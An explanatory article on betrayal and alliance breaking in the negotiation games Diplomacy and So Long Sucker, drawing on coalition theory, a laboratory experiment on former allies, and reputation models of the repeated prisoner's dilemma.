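# Betrayal and alliance breaking in multi-player negotiation games

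## Games in which players need allies but only one can win

Diplomacy and So Long Sucker are games in which players negotiate throughout, but their agreements are not binding. A player who works alone usually makes little progress, yet each game allows one player to win outright at the expense of everyone who helped. In Diplomacy, which Allan Calhamer designed, seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. In So Long Sucker, which Mel Hausner, John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik invented in 1950, four people play with coloured chips. Game theorists and linguists, and more recently AI researchers, have used the two games to study how people cooperate and fall out.

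An alliance in such a game is two or more players who help each other under an agreement that nothing outside the game enforces. A betrayal is a hostile act by one ally against another who still expects cooperation.

### Diplomacy and the support order

The seven powers are Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. The board is a map of Europe cut into provinces, 34 of which are supply centres. A power keeps one army or fleet (a "unit") for each centre it controls. Russia starts with four centres and the others with three each, which leaves twelve that players take in the opening turns. After that, a power can grow only by taking centres from another power. The first player to control 18 centres, a majority, wins alone, which players call a solo victory. The game has no dice, and in Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the only element of chance is the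 random allotment of powers at the start.

Players talk for half an hour before the first turn and for a quarter of an hour before each later one. They may leave the room in twos and threes, spread rumours, threaten each other or put an agreement in writing, but nothing they say or write is binding. Each player then secretly writes an order for every unit, and all the players reveal their orders at the same moment, so nobody can see whether an ally has kept a promise before deciding what to do.

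Allies matter because every unit has a strength of one. A province holds only one unit, and an attack fails against equal force. A unit can give up its own move to support another unit, adding one to that unit's strength, if it could have moved into the disputed province itself. The two units can belong to different players, and support between players is the basis for much of the game's negotiation, according to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022).

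*Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015), a study of messages between Diplomacy players, gives a simple example. An English army in Belgium attacks a German army in Ruhr, which holds its ground, while a French army stands in Burgundy, next to both. The result depends on the French player's orders. The last row of the table adds a second French army, in Picardy.

| French orders | English attack on Ruhr | German defence | Result |
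|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement with England; Burgundy holds | 1 | 1 | The attack fails and both armies stay where they are |
| Burgundy supports the English attack, as promised | 2 | 1 | The English army takes Ruhr; the German army must retreat or disband |
| Burgundy holds, despite the promise | 1 | 1 | The attack fails |
| Burgundy attacks Belgium with support from Picardy, despite the promise | 1 | 1 | The attack on Ruhr fails, and the French army drives the English army out of Belgium by 2 to 1 |

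The first and third rows look the same on the board, but in the third the English player was counting on help and might have used the army elsewhere after an honest refusal. The fourth row is worse for the English player than a wasted turn. A unit ordered to move cannot receive support to hold its position, so by asking the English army to attack Ruhr, the French player has also made sure that no neighbouring English unit can help defend Belgium.

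A lie can do a good deal of damage even when the liar doesn't attack. In one of the rulebook's diagrams, the Russian player tells the German player that the Russian army will leave Prussia, then orders it to hold. Relying on this promise, the German player orders an army from Berlin into Prussia and a fleet from Kiel into Berlin. The army cannot enter Prussia, so the fleet cannot enter Berlin.

### So Long Sucker

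*So Long Sucker* (Hausner, Nash and colleagues, 1964) sets out the game's original rules in about two pages. Each player starts with seven chips of one colour, and all holdings stay in view. On each move, a player places one chip of any colour they hold, either on the table to start a new pile or on top of an existing pile. They then choose who moves next from the players whose colour is missing from that pile, including themselves if their own colour is missing. If all four colours are in the pile, the next move goes to the player whose most recent chip lies furthest down.

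A player causes a capture by placing a chip directly on top of another of the same colour. The player of that colour, no matter who placed the chip, removes one chip of the pile from the game, takes the rest and moves next. Chips of other colours are the holder's prisoners, and the holder may play them, destroy them or give them away at any time.

A player who receives the move and has no chip to play is out only if every player who holds prisoners refuses to donate one, so a single ally can keep the player in the game. The last survivor wins, even with no chips.

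In *So Long Sucker*, a mathematical analysis of the endgame, De Carufel and Jerade (2024) work through a typical deal. It is Yellow's turn, and Yellow is short of chips. Red wants to capture a pile that contains a yellow chip, but can do so only if Yellow gives Red the next move. Red proposes that Yellow play a blue prisoner on an empty space and pass the move to Red, who will capture the pile and give Yellow the yellow chip in return. But Yellow has to act first, and once Red has the pile, no rule stops Red from keeping or destroying the chip.

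Because players need allies, even a weak player is worth keeping in play. The historian D. Graham Burnett, who gathered friends to try the game, reports in *The Games Game Theorists Play* that eliminating another player is seldom a good idea, since a helpless player may still become an ally.

The winner must turn on a partner because the game has no draw. If two allies outlast the other two players, they are left facing each other, and one of them has to lose. The inventors' printed introduction says only that a player may at some stage find it advantageous to go back on an agreement. Shubik (2017), in *Game Theory at Princeton, 1949-1955*, went further, writing that a winner needs coalitions and must also double-cross a partner. Sharan (2024), in *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'*, likewise calls betrayal inevitable.

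Strictly, the rules require only that the winner outlast every ally. A player who promises help with a single capture, gives it, and attacks two moves later has broken no promise. But it may not be possible to win through such small bargains alone. Shubik, who played the game with its other inventors, evidently thought it wasn't. His view is understandable, because a partner who knows that the help will stop after one capture has little reason to give help that brings a benefit only later.

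### Why interests both agree and conflict

Game theorists call both Diplomacy and So Long Sucker non-cooperative. As De Carufel and Jerade explain, this means that players cannot make enforceable deals, as they could in a cooperative game. The term is misleading to newcomers, because players in both games cooperate all the time. Their agreements last only as long as each party prefers to keep them.

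Both are also mixed-motive games, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. This is true of Diplomacy even though the map has a fixed total of 34 supply centres. Once every centre has an owner, the players as a group can gain nothing more, but any two of them can still gain by taking centres from a third. Those two both want to take the third player's centres, but each wants the larger share, and their interests conflict completely over which of them should reach 18. Chess has no such mixture of motives, and communication has no value there, as Bakhtin and colleagues point out.

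The players' messages to each other are cheap talk, meaning that they have no direct effect on payoffs and bind nobody. They can still be very useful. A support order in Diplomacy fails unless it names exactly the move that the other unit makes, so even two allies who intend to help each other have to compare plans first. But a dishonest ally learns from the same conversation where the other's units will be and which of them will have left home.

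Diplomacy and So Long Sucker expose a trusting player in different ways. In Diplomacy, players can negotiate privately, and they all submit their orders simultaneously, so each ally must commit without seeing what the other has ordered. In So Long Sucker, players must negotiate in front of everyone and may not make agreements before the game begins. They also move one at a time, so the ally who acts first bears most of the risk.

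### What a draw is worth

Under Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), a game ends only when one player reaches 18 centres or the players agree to a draw, which all survivors share equally. Draws matter because solo victories are rare. Niculae and colleagues observe that allies often settle for a shared result, which carries less prestige, although some coalitions break up when a member tries to win alone.

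How tempting it is to betray an ally depends on the scoring. Under the basic draw-size system in *Tournament Scoring* (2020), a solo winner takes all the points, the members of a draw split them equally, and everyone else gets zero. *Scoring in Diplomacy Tournaments* gives typical figures of 60 points for a win, 30 each for a two-way draw, and 20 each for a three-way draw. If two strong allies and one weak player remain, the allies get 20 points each if the game stops now, and 30 each if they eliminate the third player first. They can then stop with a worthwhile score without attacking each other, so the alliance can last to the end of the game. If only a solo victory counted, a two-way draw would be worth nothing, and each ally would have a strong reason to play on.

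Although a lasting alliance is possible, the same article on tournament scoring warns against assuming that a dominant alliance will hold until the draw, since in its author's experience a lot can happen before then. A player who thinks a solo is within reach can still try to take the 30 points that the ally would receive.

Birsan (2003), in *North American Face to Face Tournament Scoring Systems*, notes that every system rates a win above any other result, but that systems differ in how they score games nobody wins. Some competitions score those games by the number of centres each player holds, which rewards taking a centre from an ally on the last turn even if a solo win was never possible. Under pure draw-size scoring, taking that centre earns nothing, provided that the ally survives and the draw goes ahead. The 2023 rulebook lets a group agree to stop after a set number of turns or hours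 and declares the player with the most centres the winner, so one late theft could decide a close game.

Players also differ in their aims. Calhamer's *Objectives Other Than Winning* describes a long argument between a "Win Only" school, for whom a player with no hope of winning should try for a draw, and a "Strong Second" school, which wants to give credit for other results too. A player who values second place may keep helping an ally who is about to win, while a "Win Only" player should abandon that ally and join whoever is trying to stop the solo.

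So Long Sucker has a similar variant. In the Hofstra version, which De Carufel and Jerade analyse, the first player eliminated scores one point, the second two, the third three and the winner four. The last two players still cannot share first place, but the runner-up scores three points, whereas the original rules give nothing for coming second.

### Telling betrayal from other hostile acts

In the Belgium example, the French player betrays the English player by promising support and then taking Belgium. If the French player instead announces before the orders go in that the alliance is over, and then attacks, the English player has had the chance to keep the army at home and ask a neighbour for support. The attack may be just as damaging, but it is not a betrayal, because the victim no longer expected cooperation. The German player in Ruhr never had an agreement with England, so the open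 hostility between them breaks no promise.

Withheld support is harder to classify. A French player who promises to support an English attack and then orders the army to hold has broken the agreement, and the move is hostile if it was meant to make the attack fail. The orders alone do not show intent, because players sometimes write the wrong order, and under the rules a mistaken order stands if it is legal. Allies also sometimes send two units into the same empty province so that they block each other and no one gets in, which looks like a conflict to an outsider. Niculae and colleagues exclude such ambiguous moves from their definition of hostility and count only clear ones, such as invading the other player's territory or supporting an enemy's attack.

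A betrayal can damage trust and reputation. Trust is one player's estimate of how likely another is to keep an agreement, and the English player's trust in the French player will presumably fall at once. Reputation is what players in general believe about someone based on that person's past conduct. In So Long Sucker, everybody at the table hears the promise and sees it broken. In Diplomacy, the other five players see only the orders, and learn of a private promise if the victim tells them and they believe it. Reputation can also outlast a single game. De Carufel and Jerade note that betrayal may be more rewarding than cooperation among people who play once, but that people who expect to meet again have reason to build a reputation for keeping their word.

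## Why an alliance weakens once its common enemy is gone

Allies in Diplomacy or So Long Sucker usually have a common enemy whose strength gives them their reason to cooperate. While that player is dangerous, each ally gains more from keeping the other in the game than from defeating them. Suppose England has 13 supply centres, France 9 and Turkey 12, and England and France are allied against Turkey. If the English player started taking French centres, the French armies holding off Turkey would have to turn and face England, and the Turkish player would take some French centres too.

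A few years later, Turkey is down to 2 centres, England has 17 and France 15. The French armies no longer protect England from anything. England needs one more centre to win, and France holds all but two of those England doesn't own. The two players may like each other as much as before, but the English player now has little to gain from France's survival and could win alone by attacking.

The French player can see this coming while Turkey is still strong, and might reasonably ask whether to help defeat Turkey at all.

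### Coalitions that hold without enforcement

Game theorists approach this kind of question by backward induction, working out the best move at the end of a game and then reasoning back to the start. In *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (2006), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin use this method to study ruling groups such as military juntas, whose members cannot make binding promises to each other. They published the work in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*.

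In this model, each player has a known strength. Under majority rule, any group with more than half of the total strength can permanently remove everyone else, and the removed players' strength no longer counts. The remaining players can then do the same to each other, until nobody wants to go further. Every player wants above all to be in the final group, and then to have as large a share of its strength as possible.

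A coalition is self-enforcing if it contains no smaller group that is both strong enough to remove the rest and self-enforcing itself. This definition is recursive and starts with single players, who are always self-enforcing because they have no partners to remove them. From there, one can check pairs, then groups of three, and so on. A group that could take control but would then break up doesn't threaten the larger coalition, because some of its members would later be removed themselves and so should refuse to take part.

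Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that under majority rule, two-person coalitions are almost never self-enforcing, whereas coalitions of three or more can be. Unless the two players in a pair are exactly equal, the stronger one has more than half of their combined strength and can remove the weaker. The researchers therefore suggest that juntas of three should be more common than juntas of two.

Take three players with strengths of 3, 4 and 5. The total is 12, so any two of them can remove the third.

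| Alliance | Player removed | What happens next | Who should refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 4 | 5 | 4 removes 3 | 3 |
| 3 and 5 | 4 | 5 removes 3 | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 3 | 5 removes 4 | 4 |

Suppose three players have strengths 3, 4 and 5. If any two allied to eliminate the third, one of the two would be eliminated next. The player of strength 3, for example, is safe from the player of strength 4 only while the player of strength 5 is still there. If all three players reason this far ahead, nobody attacks and they all survive.

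If a player of strength 10 joins players of strength 3, 4 and 5, the total rises to 22, and the three smaller players, with 12 between them, can remove the newcomer. They have good reason to, because the newcomer could offer an alliance to any one or two of them, but would be stronger than those partners combined and could remove them afterwards. Once the newcomer is gone, the remaining three are a stable group again. Their alliance survives the loss of its common enemy because none of them can safely turn on another.

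The result changes if the three smaller players have strengths of 2, 3 and 6. Together they have 11 out of 21, which is still enough to remove the player of strength 10. But the player of strength 6 would then be stronger than the other two combined and could remove them both. The strongest player's presence protects the two weakest from this, so they should refuse to join the attack. No other alliance is any safer for its weaker members, so all four players survive.

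Strength can also be a handicap. Suppose the fourth player, facing players of strength 3, 4 and 5, had a strength of 4.5 instead of 10. Any three of the four could now form a stable group. Each member wants the largest possible share, so they choose the group with the smallest total, which is 3, 4 and 4.5. The player of strength 5 is left out, and the fourth player, who would have been removed at strength 10, survives. This fits what Acemoglu and colleagues found, that under some conditions the final coalition excludes the most powerful individuals.

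These results depend on how easy it is to remove someone. If a group needs more than two thirds of the total strength instead of more than half, the players with 4 and 5 can still remove the player with 3, since they have 9 out of 12. Their alliance is then safe, because 5 is less than two thirds of 9 and neither can remove the other. The weakest player has lost the protection that majority rule gave. Diplomacy is somewhere between the two cases. An attack fails against equal force, so a small advantage in units may not be enough to break through an ally's defences, particularly if the ally has kept units at home.

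### Why players join alliances that will not last

If real players reasoned like those in the model, the player of strength 3 would never help the player of strength 4 remove the player of strength 5, and nobody would be betrayed after a shared victory. Real players are betrayed that way, so something must lead them into alliances that players in the model would refuse.

One likely reason is that the winners take what the loser held. In the model, a defeated player's strength vanishes, but in Diplomacy the supply centres pass to whoever occupies them. For example, players of strength 3 and 4 might defeat the player of strength 5 and divide all 5 points between them.

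| How they divide the 5 points | Weaker ally ends with | Stronger ally ends with | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger ally takes everything | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| In proportion to their strength | 5.1 | 6.9 | 1.7 |
| Equally | 5.5 | 6.5 | 1 |
| 3 to the weaker, 2 to the stronger | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 to the weaker, 1 to the stronger | 7 | 5 | 2, in favour of the weaker |

The allies end up equal only if the weaker one takes 3 of the 5 points. Dividing the points equally or in proportion to strength leaves the weaker ally vulnerable, though either method may seem fair. To catch up, the weaker ally always needs half of what the two allies capture plus half of the original difference in their strength. If that difference is larger than everything the enemy had, no division can make the allies equal.

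The stronger ally has little reason to accept the smaller share, and a promise to hand over the difference later is not binding. When the time comes to keep that promise, the enemy is gone and the stronger ally no longer needs help. The weaker ally would have to collect the extra share during the war, while the stronger one still depends on the alliance.

Captured resources also give both players a reason to join the alliance. The weaker ally might come out ahead by taking 4 of the 5 points, and could then remove the other. Neither player knows who will be next to the best territory when the enemy collapses, so both can join expecting to end up the stronger partner.

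The final division is especially delicate in Diplomacy because an even split of the 34 centres leaves each of two allies with 17, one short of a win. If the allies hold 14 and 13 centres and their last opponent holds 7, the stronger ally would have to take 3 of those and the weaker ally 4 to reach an even split. An ally who took one more than that would win the game.

Players can also misjudge what will happen. The model assumes that everyone knows everyone's strength and can follow the consequences to the end, which is hard in a real game. The game So Long Sucker is a useful test of how hard this is, because De Carufel and Jerade have worked out exactly who wins one version of its endgame, in which two players remain, only chips in their colours are left, and neither player donates chips to the other.

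Blue is the player about to move, and Red is the other player. Blue counts the blue chips in hand and those in every blue-topped pile of two or more chips, since Blue can capture all of those piles in the same turn. Red counts red chips the same way, but leaves out the red-topped pile with the most red chips, because Blue will cover it with a blue chip before giving up the move, so Red can't capture it. Blue can force a win if Blue has at least one blue chip in hand and either Blue has the higher count or Red has no red chips in hand. Otherwise, Red can force a win.

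Suppose Blue has three blue chips in hand, Red has two red ones, and the only pile on the table is red, blue, red from bottom to top. The winner depends on who moves first. If Blue moves first, Blue will cover the pile, so Blue's count is 3 to Red's 2 and Blue wins. If Red moves first, Red can capture the pile and win by 4 to 3. When the table is empty and the players have equal numbers of their own chips, the player who moves first loses.

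In a two-player endgame, prisoners, the captured chips of the other player's colour, do not affect who can win. A player who puts a prisoner on an empty space, or on a pile with their own colour on top, gets the next move again. Putting it on a pile with the opponent's colour on top gives the opponent a capture. While three or four players remain, a player can offer a prisoner to its original owner in return for help, as Red did with the yellow chip in the deal described earlier. Prisoners lose this use in the endgame because the only person left to bargain with is the opponent.

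In these positions, two allies who know the rule and are about to eliminate the third player can work out which of them would then win. The one who would lose should keep the third player alive. In the model of coalitions, the same is true of the weaker member of a pair.

But De Carufel and Jerade have solved only the case with two players and two colours, and in a real game chips from eliminated players may still be in someone's hand or on the table. De Carufel and Jerade expect similar methods to work for two players with more colours, but think that three players may require different tools. The decision that matters most to the ally who gets eliminated comes when three players are left. Nobody has published a formula for that position, so a player who helps to eliminate the wrong opponent may just have miscalculated.

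A player who foresees the betrayal may still have no better option than to join the alliance. The peaceful outcome for players of strength 3, 4 and 5 requires all of them to stand still, which So Long Sucker does not allow, because each move uses up a chip and the game continues until one player is left. A weak player who turns down a bad alliance may be the next to go out, while one who accepts it gains time in which the stronger ally might make a mistake. Under the original rules, a small chance of winning later is better than none. Under the Hofstra scoring, a weaker ally who reaches the last two and then loses still gets three points, compared with one for going out first.

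In Diplomacy, the survivors can stop fighting by agreeing to a draw. Under the tournament scoring given earlier, each player receives 20 points for a three-way draw and 30 for a two-way draw. The weaker of two allies can accept the 20 points now or help eliminate the third player and hope for 30. If the weaker ally has no chance of winning alone and would score nothing if betrayed, eliminating the third player is the better choice only if the chance that the stronger ally will then settle for a draw is greater than two in three. A player who trusts the ally that much can reasonably go ahead and still be betrayed.

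### Riker's argument about coalitions that are too large

The political scientist William Riker reached a related conclusion in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) by looking at what coalitions have to divide. He worked mainly with zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the others' loss. A coalition in such a game can profit only at the expense of the players outside it, so a coalition of everyone wins nothing.

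Riker then argued that in situations resembling zero-sum games with several players, people form coalitions just large enough, as far as they can judge, to ensure that they win. He called this the size principle. Any extra member wants a share of the winnings without adding to them. By this reasoning, defeating the last enemy turns a winning coalition into a coalition of everyone, whose members can then gain only at each other's expense.

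Under draw-size scoring in Diplomacy, a game is worth the same total number of points however many survivors share them. Once the other players are out, each of the last two can raise their score only by lowering the other's.

Riker's size principle and the model of Acemoglu and colleagues give different answers for three players of strength 3, 4 and 5. The size principle favours an alliance of 3 and 4 against the strongest player, because their combined strength of 7 out of 12 makes theirs the smallest winning coalition. But Riker allowed partners to pay each other to settle how to share what they win. If nothing enforces that settlement, the player of strength 3 has no protection from the player of strength 4 once the strongest player is gone. The later model's assumption better suits games without binding agreements, though Riker's explanation of why the winners turn on each other still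 holds.

Riker found historical support in the coalitions that won the Napoleonic Wars and the two world wars. Each included most of the great powers of its day, and each broke up soon after victory. In January 1815, while the powers were still negotiating the European settlement at the Congress of Vienna, Britain and Austria signed a secret treaty with France against Russia and Prussia, their allies against Napoleon. Riker also pointed to American political parties that split after their main rival collapsed. By 1824 the Federalists no longer mattered nationally, and four candidates from the surviving party ran against each other for president that year.

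Some wartime alliances weakened before the enemy was beaten. *Brothers in arms* (Ke, Konrad and Morath, 2013) draws on a history of the First World War in which Britain and France cooperated on economic policy for most of the war, but stopped once victory became certain and they began to plan for German reparations. They then became the main competitors for shares of the reparations. American officers looked even further ahead in January 1941, almost a year before the United States entered the Second World War. In a document for delegates to talks with the British, they warned that Britain never lost sight of its postwar interests and advised the delegates to protect American interests in the same way.

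These examples show that victorious allies often quarrel, but they are weak evidence for why. Allies in a world war also differ in ideology, and the end of a war changes many things besides the number of enemies. International politics is also not zero-sum, since all the victors lose if they start another war. A reader looking only for alliances that collapsed would miss NATO, which outlasted the Soviet Union, the enemy its members had formed it to oppose, and took in new members afterwards.

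Other political scientists questioned the size principle itself. Kenneth Shepsle (1974), in *On the Size of Winning Coalitions*, agreed that there are pressures towards the smallest winning coalition, but argued that they cannot keep a coalition at that size. One possible reason is that players left out of a coalition can make its members better offers. If players of strength 3 and 4 agree to attack a player of strength 5, the strongest player can offer the weakest a better bargain, and the player of strength 4 can then make a better offer to either of them. An alliance may therefore break up well before its enemy is defeated, because the enemy has won over one of its members.

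In *Testing Theories of Coalition Formation in the European Context* (1971), Eric Browne objected that the principle often fails to identify which of several possible coalitions will form, and that party leaders who cannot count on all their members' votes may want a larger majority than they strictly need. Similarly, a Diplomacy player who isn't sure that an ally will send the promised support may want a third, seemingly unnecessary ally as insurance. The alliance may then still have more members than it needs when the enemy falls.

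### How hard former allies fight each other

Ke, Konrad and Morath used a laboratory experiment to study whether allies fight each other less fiercely than strangers would, because no war allows that comparison. They also wanted to know whether people hold back against an outside enemy when they expect to fight their ally afterwards, as backward induction implies they should.

A 2010 discussion version of the paper describes an experiment with 240 students in Munich. In the main game, two allies, A and B, compete with an outside player, C, for a prize of 450 points. All three choose at the same time how many points of effort to spend, up to 250 each, and they lose those points whether they win or not. A wheel of fortune then picks the winning side, with each side's chance equal to its share of the total effort. If the allies spend 100 points between them and C spends 200, the allies have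 one chance in three.

Ke and colleagues varied what happened when the allies won. In one version, A and B each received half of the prize. In another, they competed for the whole prize in a second contest with the same rules. A separate group of 24 students played only that second contest, without having been allies first. In all versions, the students played 12 rounds, and the computer kept regrouping them so that they couldn't build a relationship with a particular partner.

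Theory predicts that allies who care only about their own earnings will put in little effort even if they share the prize equally, because each benefits from the other's effort and would rather leave the work to the other. They should put in even less if they expect to fight each other for the prize after beating C. An ally who will share the prize gets 225 points after a victory. An ally who will have to fight for it has an even chance of winning 450 points but should spend 112.5 points on the fight, so beating C is worth only 112.5 points on average.

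The figures below compare the predicted effort with the students' actual effort in the last six rounds, when they had some experience of the game. The observed figures are converted from the 2010 statistical estimates and rounded.

| Effort in points | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B together against C, with equal shares to follow | 50 | 148 |
| A and B together against C, with a fight to follow | 18 | 134 |
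| C against allies who will share | 100 | 137 |
| C against allies who will fight each other | 72 | 165 |
| Each former ally in the second contest | 112.5 | 172 |
| Each stranger in the same contest | 112.5 | 180 |

The students spent far more than the theory predicted, as people generally do in such experiments. Allies who would later fight each other for the prize put in nearly as much effort as those who would share it, and the difference could have been due to chance. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, 48% of those who faced a second contest said they had tried to spend less than their ally and benefit from the ally's effort, compared with about 32% of those who shared the prize.

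Having won together did not make the allies fight each other noticeably less hard. The gap between 172 and 180 points was small and well within what chance could produce. Two former allies used up about three quarters of the prize fighting over it, so each came away from the second contest with about 53 points on average, compared with the 225 each would have had by sharing.

In the published 2013 article, Ke and colleagues reach stronger conclusions. They report that former allies fight each other more vigorously than strangers do, and that allies anticipate this fight and so put less effort into defeating the outside enemy. The 2010 version supports neither finding, and its comparison group of 24 strangers was small. Both versions agree that solidarity between allies does not carry over into the fight for the prize. It is less certain that having been allies makes people fight harder, or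 that the prospect of a later fight weakens the alliance while its enemy is still there.

Some students seem to have felt loyal to their former allies, but this hardly affected what they did. In the 2010 questionnaire, 38% of former allies said they had tried to keep effort low so that both players would earn more, compared with 17% of strangers. Yet many former allies chose the maximum effort of 250 points. The averages may have hidden some loyalty, because the pairs who beat C had tended to spend heavily and may have been more competitive to begin with. Ke and colleagues allowed for this in their analysis and still found no significant evidence that shared history reduced the fighting.

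Ke and colleagues did find that, in the first six rounds, students spent more fighting their partner for the prize in the second contest if that partner had spent a lot against C. The researchers think the students took the partner's earlier effort as a sign of how hard the partner would fight next, and prepared for it.

The students could not talk to their partners, and the rules forced them into the second contest. The experiment therefore measures how fiercely allies compete once their alliance is over, not how many would have ended it themselves. In Diplomacy, an ally can decide to stop at a draw, and can spend years of the game persuading the other player to do the same.

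## When it pays to break an alliance

In Diplomacy, two allies who are winning a war can each either cooperate for another season (one round of orders) or launch a surprise attack. The attack brings an immediate gain, perhaps several supply centres that the partner has left undefended, but it ends the alliance and forfeits the gains from further cooperation. Betrayal is worthwhile if the immediate gain is larger than that loss.

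### The gain now and the value it destroys

Suppose two allies each get 3 points for a season of alliance and 1 point for a season of war with each other. A player who betrays the other gets 8 points that season, and the two are at war from then on. The common enemy may collapse, after which the alliance no longer matters. Let p be the chance, each season, that the alliance will still matter in the next one. Assume for now that once it stops mattering, both players' prospects are the same whether or not they have fought each other.

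On average, keeping the alliance is then worth

3 + 3p + 3p² + … = 3 / (1 − p)

and betraying the partner now is worth

8 + p + p² + … = 8 + p / (1 − p).

Multiplying both by 1 − p shows that keeping the alliance is at least as good as betraying it when 3 ≥ 8 − 7p, or p ≥ 5/7 (about 0.71). For other payoffs, the threshold for p is (betrayal payoff − alliance payoff) / (betrayal payoff − war payoff).

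A player who betrays an ally gains 5 points now but loses 2 points in every later season in which the alliance would have mattered. The average number of such seasons is p / (1 − p).

| Chance that the alliance still matters next season | Later seasons, on average | Keep the alliance | Betray now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (strong enemy) | 9 | 30 | 17 |
| 5/7 (the threshold) | 2.5 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 0.5 (enemy nearly beaten) | 1 | 6 | 9 |

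The players' characters and the payoffs for each season are the same in every row. The ally is 13 points better off staying loyal while the enemy is strong, but 3 points better off attacking once the enemy is nearly beaten. This shift in incentive adds to the effect of the change in the balance of strength when the enemy falls.

The threshold assumes that the victim never makes peace. If the victim fights for one season and then forgives, the betrayer loses at most 2 points, so betrayal is worthwhile however long the game lasts. With a strong enemy and p at 0.9, the betrayer's expected loss is about 4.9 points if the victim fights for three seasons and about 6.2 if the victim fights for four, so the victim must fight for at least four seasons for the loss to exceed the gain of 5.

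The benefit of betrayal also depends on how badly the attack damages the victim. If the victim can no longer fight back, a season of war may be worth as much to the betrayer as a season of alliance, and the betrayer loses nothing later. An attack that takes the eighteenth supply centre ends the game. A player who takes one centre but leaves the victim's army intact gains little and starts a war with someone who can still fight back. The assumption that both players' later prospects are equal also makes loyalty look better than it is, since a successful betrayer normally enters the endgame with more centres.

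### What a known last season does

This calculation assumes there is always some chance of another season. Without that chance, the case for loyalty fails. Suppose the players have agreed to stop after ten seasons, and a player who stays loyal but is betrayed loses 3 points that season. In the tenth season, attacking is better whatever the ally does. It earns 8 points instead of 3 if the ally helps, and 1 point instead of a loss of 3 if the ally attacks too.

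Both players know they will fight in the tenth season whatever they do in the ninth, so neither can earn better treatment by cooperating in the ninth. They therefore fight in the ninth season too and, by backward induction, in every earlier season. Each player ends up with 10 points, although ten seasons of alliance would have given them 30 each.

Game theorists call this situation a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting (refusing to cooperate), whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

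A predictable collapse of the common enemy can have the same effect as a fixed last season. If England and France both foresee that Turkey will fall in two years, each can expect the other to attack then. Cooperating in the season before won't prevent that attack, so each has a reason to attack in that season instead. The 5/7 threshold doesn't cover this case because it applies only when the chance of another season is constant.

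Uncertainty about when the game will end helps keep an alliance together, and Diplomacy's ordinary rules set no final season. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation is possible even when the number of rounds is only very slightly short of common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when both players know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. Two players who both know when the game will stop may therefore still be able to cooperate if one of them isn't sure what the other knows.

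### How a small doubt about the partner sustains cooperation

People often cooperate even when they know how many rounds they will play. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) set out to explain this while still assuming that players are rational and selfish. They added only the assumption that one player thinks there is a small chance that the other can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's previous move.

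Suppose England has this doubt about France, and simplify the choice so that England can either cooperate until France attacks or attack from the start. France is either committed to tit-for-tat or will attack from the start. With the points used above and n seasons left, cooperating is the better choice if the chance that France is committed is at least 4 / (2n − 3). The threshold is 80% with four seasons left, 24% with ten and just under 10% with 22. It falls because a longer game offers more seasons of shared gains, while England can be hurt by misplaced trust only once.

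In the full model, a self-interested French player does not attack from the start, because attacking an ally who had just cooperated would show England that France was not committed to tit-for-tat. Backward induction would then apply again, and the two would fight until the end. By imitating a committed cooperator, France keeps England's help for longer, so cooperation is safer for England than the simplified choice suggests.

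As the end approaches, France's reputation loses value because fewer seasons remain to use it, and eventually France does better by attacking. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit. This limit depends on the payoffs and on how likely England thought it was that France was committed, but not on the length of the game. In the equilibria that are best for the two players, they cooperate for almost all of a very long game, with defection confined to the end. Kreps and colleagues did not work out how the players behave at the end, which they considered very complex.

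The proof by Kreps and colleagues guarantees much less for a short game. With the points used here and a 10% chance that France is committed to tit-for-tat, the guarantee that a self-interested France will imitate that strategy holds only while more than 152 seasons remain. No game of Diplomacy lasts that long. Kreps and colleagues acknowledged that their limits were loose and that cooperation could last much closer to the end. Still, for a game of 20 or 30 seasons, the model explains why cooperation might survive but doesn't predict that it will.

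In a variation of the model, nobody is deceived. England knows that France is self-interested, but France isn't sure that England knows. France still acts like a committed cooperator, hoping England will believe it, and England pretends to because it also gains from cooperation. Two Diplomacy players who each privately expect the alliance to end in an attack could cooperate like this for years of the game.

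Kreps and colleagues also considered players who suspect that their partner might prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting a partner who cooperates. With this kind of doubt, cooperation requires both players to have it, and is still only one possible outcome because each must also expect the other to cooperate.

Andreoni and Miller (1993) tested the reputation model in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They varied whether participants could build a reputation and how likely participants thought their opponent was to be irrational or altruistic. They concluded that the responses strongly supported the model.

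### Saving a betrayal for the right moment

In the 1982 model, every round has the same payoffs, and a partner defects because the game is nearing its end. In Diplomacy, the gain from a surprise attack varies from season to season. An attack may gain one centre while the victim's armies are at home and four after they have all gone east.

In Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985), one player must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain, and can judge the other's reliability only by their conduct. A player who keeps giving accurate information or useful help becomes credible. A hostile player can therefore gain by behaving well while little is at stake, then betraying the other player's trust when the stakes are high.

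A French player might tell the truth about France's orders for several years, while a lie would win only one centre, and then lie in the season when England trusts France enough to send every army east. If lying now gains one centre and lying later would gain four, waiting is better as long as the later opportunity has more than a one in four chance of arising. France also benefits from the alliance in the meantime, which is another reason to wait.

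An ally's record of kept promises is worth less to England than it seems, because it is evidence of friendliness only to the extent that hostile players find promises hard to keep. Suppose half of all possible allies are friendly and half are hostile. If every hostile ally waits for a big opportunity to betray England, both kinds have identical records until then, and England should still put the chance that its ally is friendly at 50%. If half of the hostile allies break a promise earlier, a clean record raises that chance to two in three.

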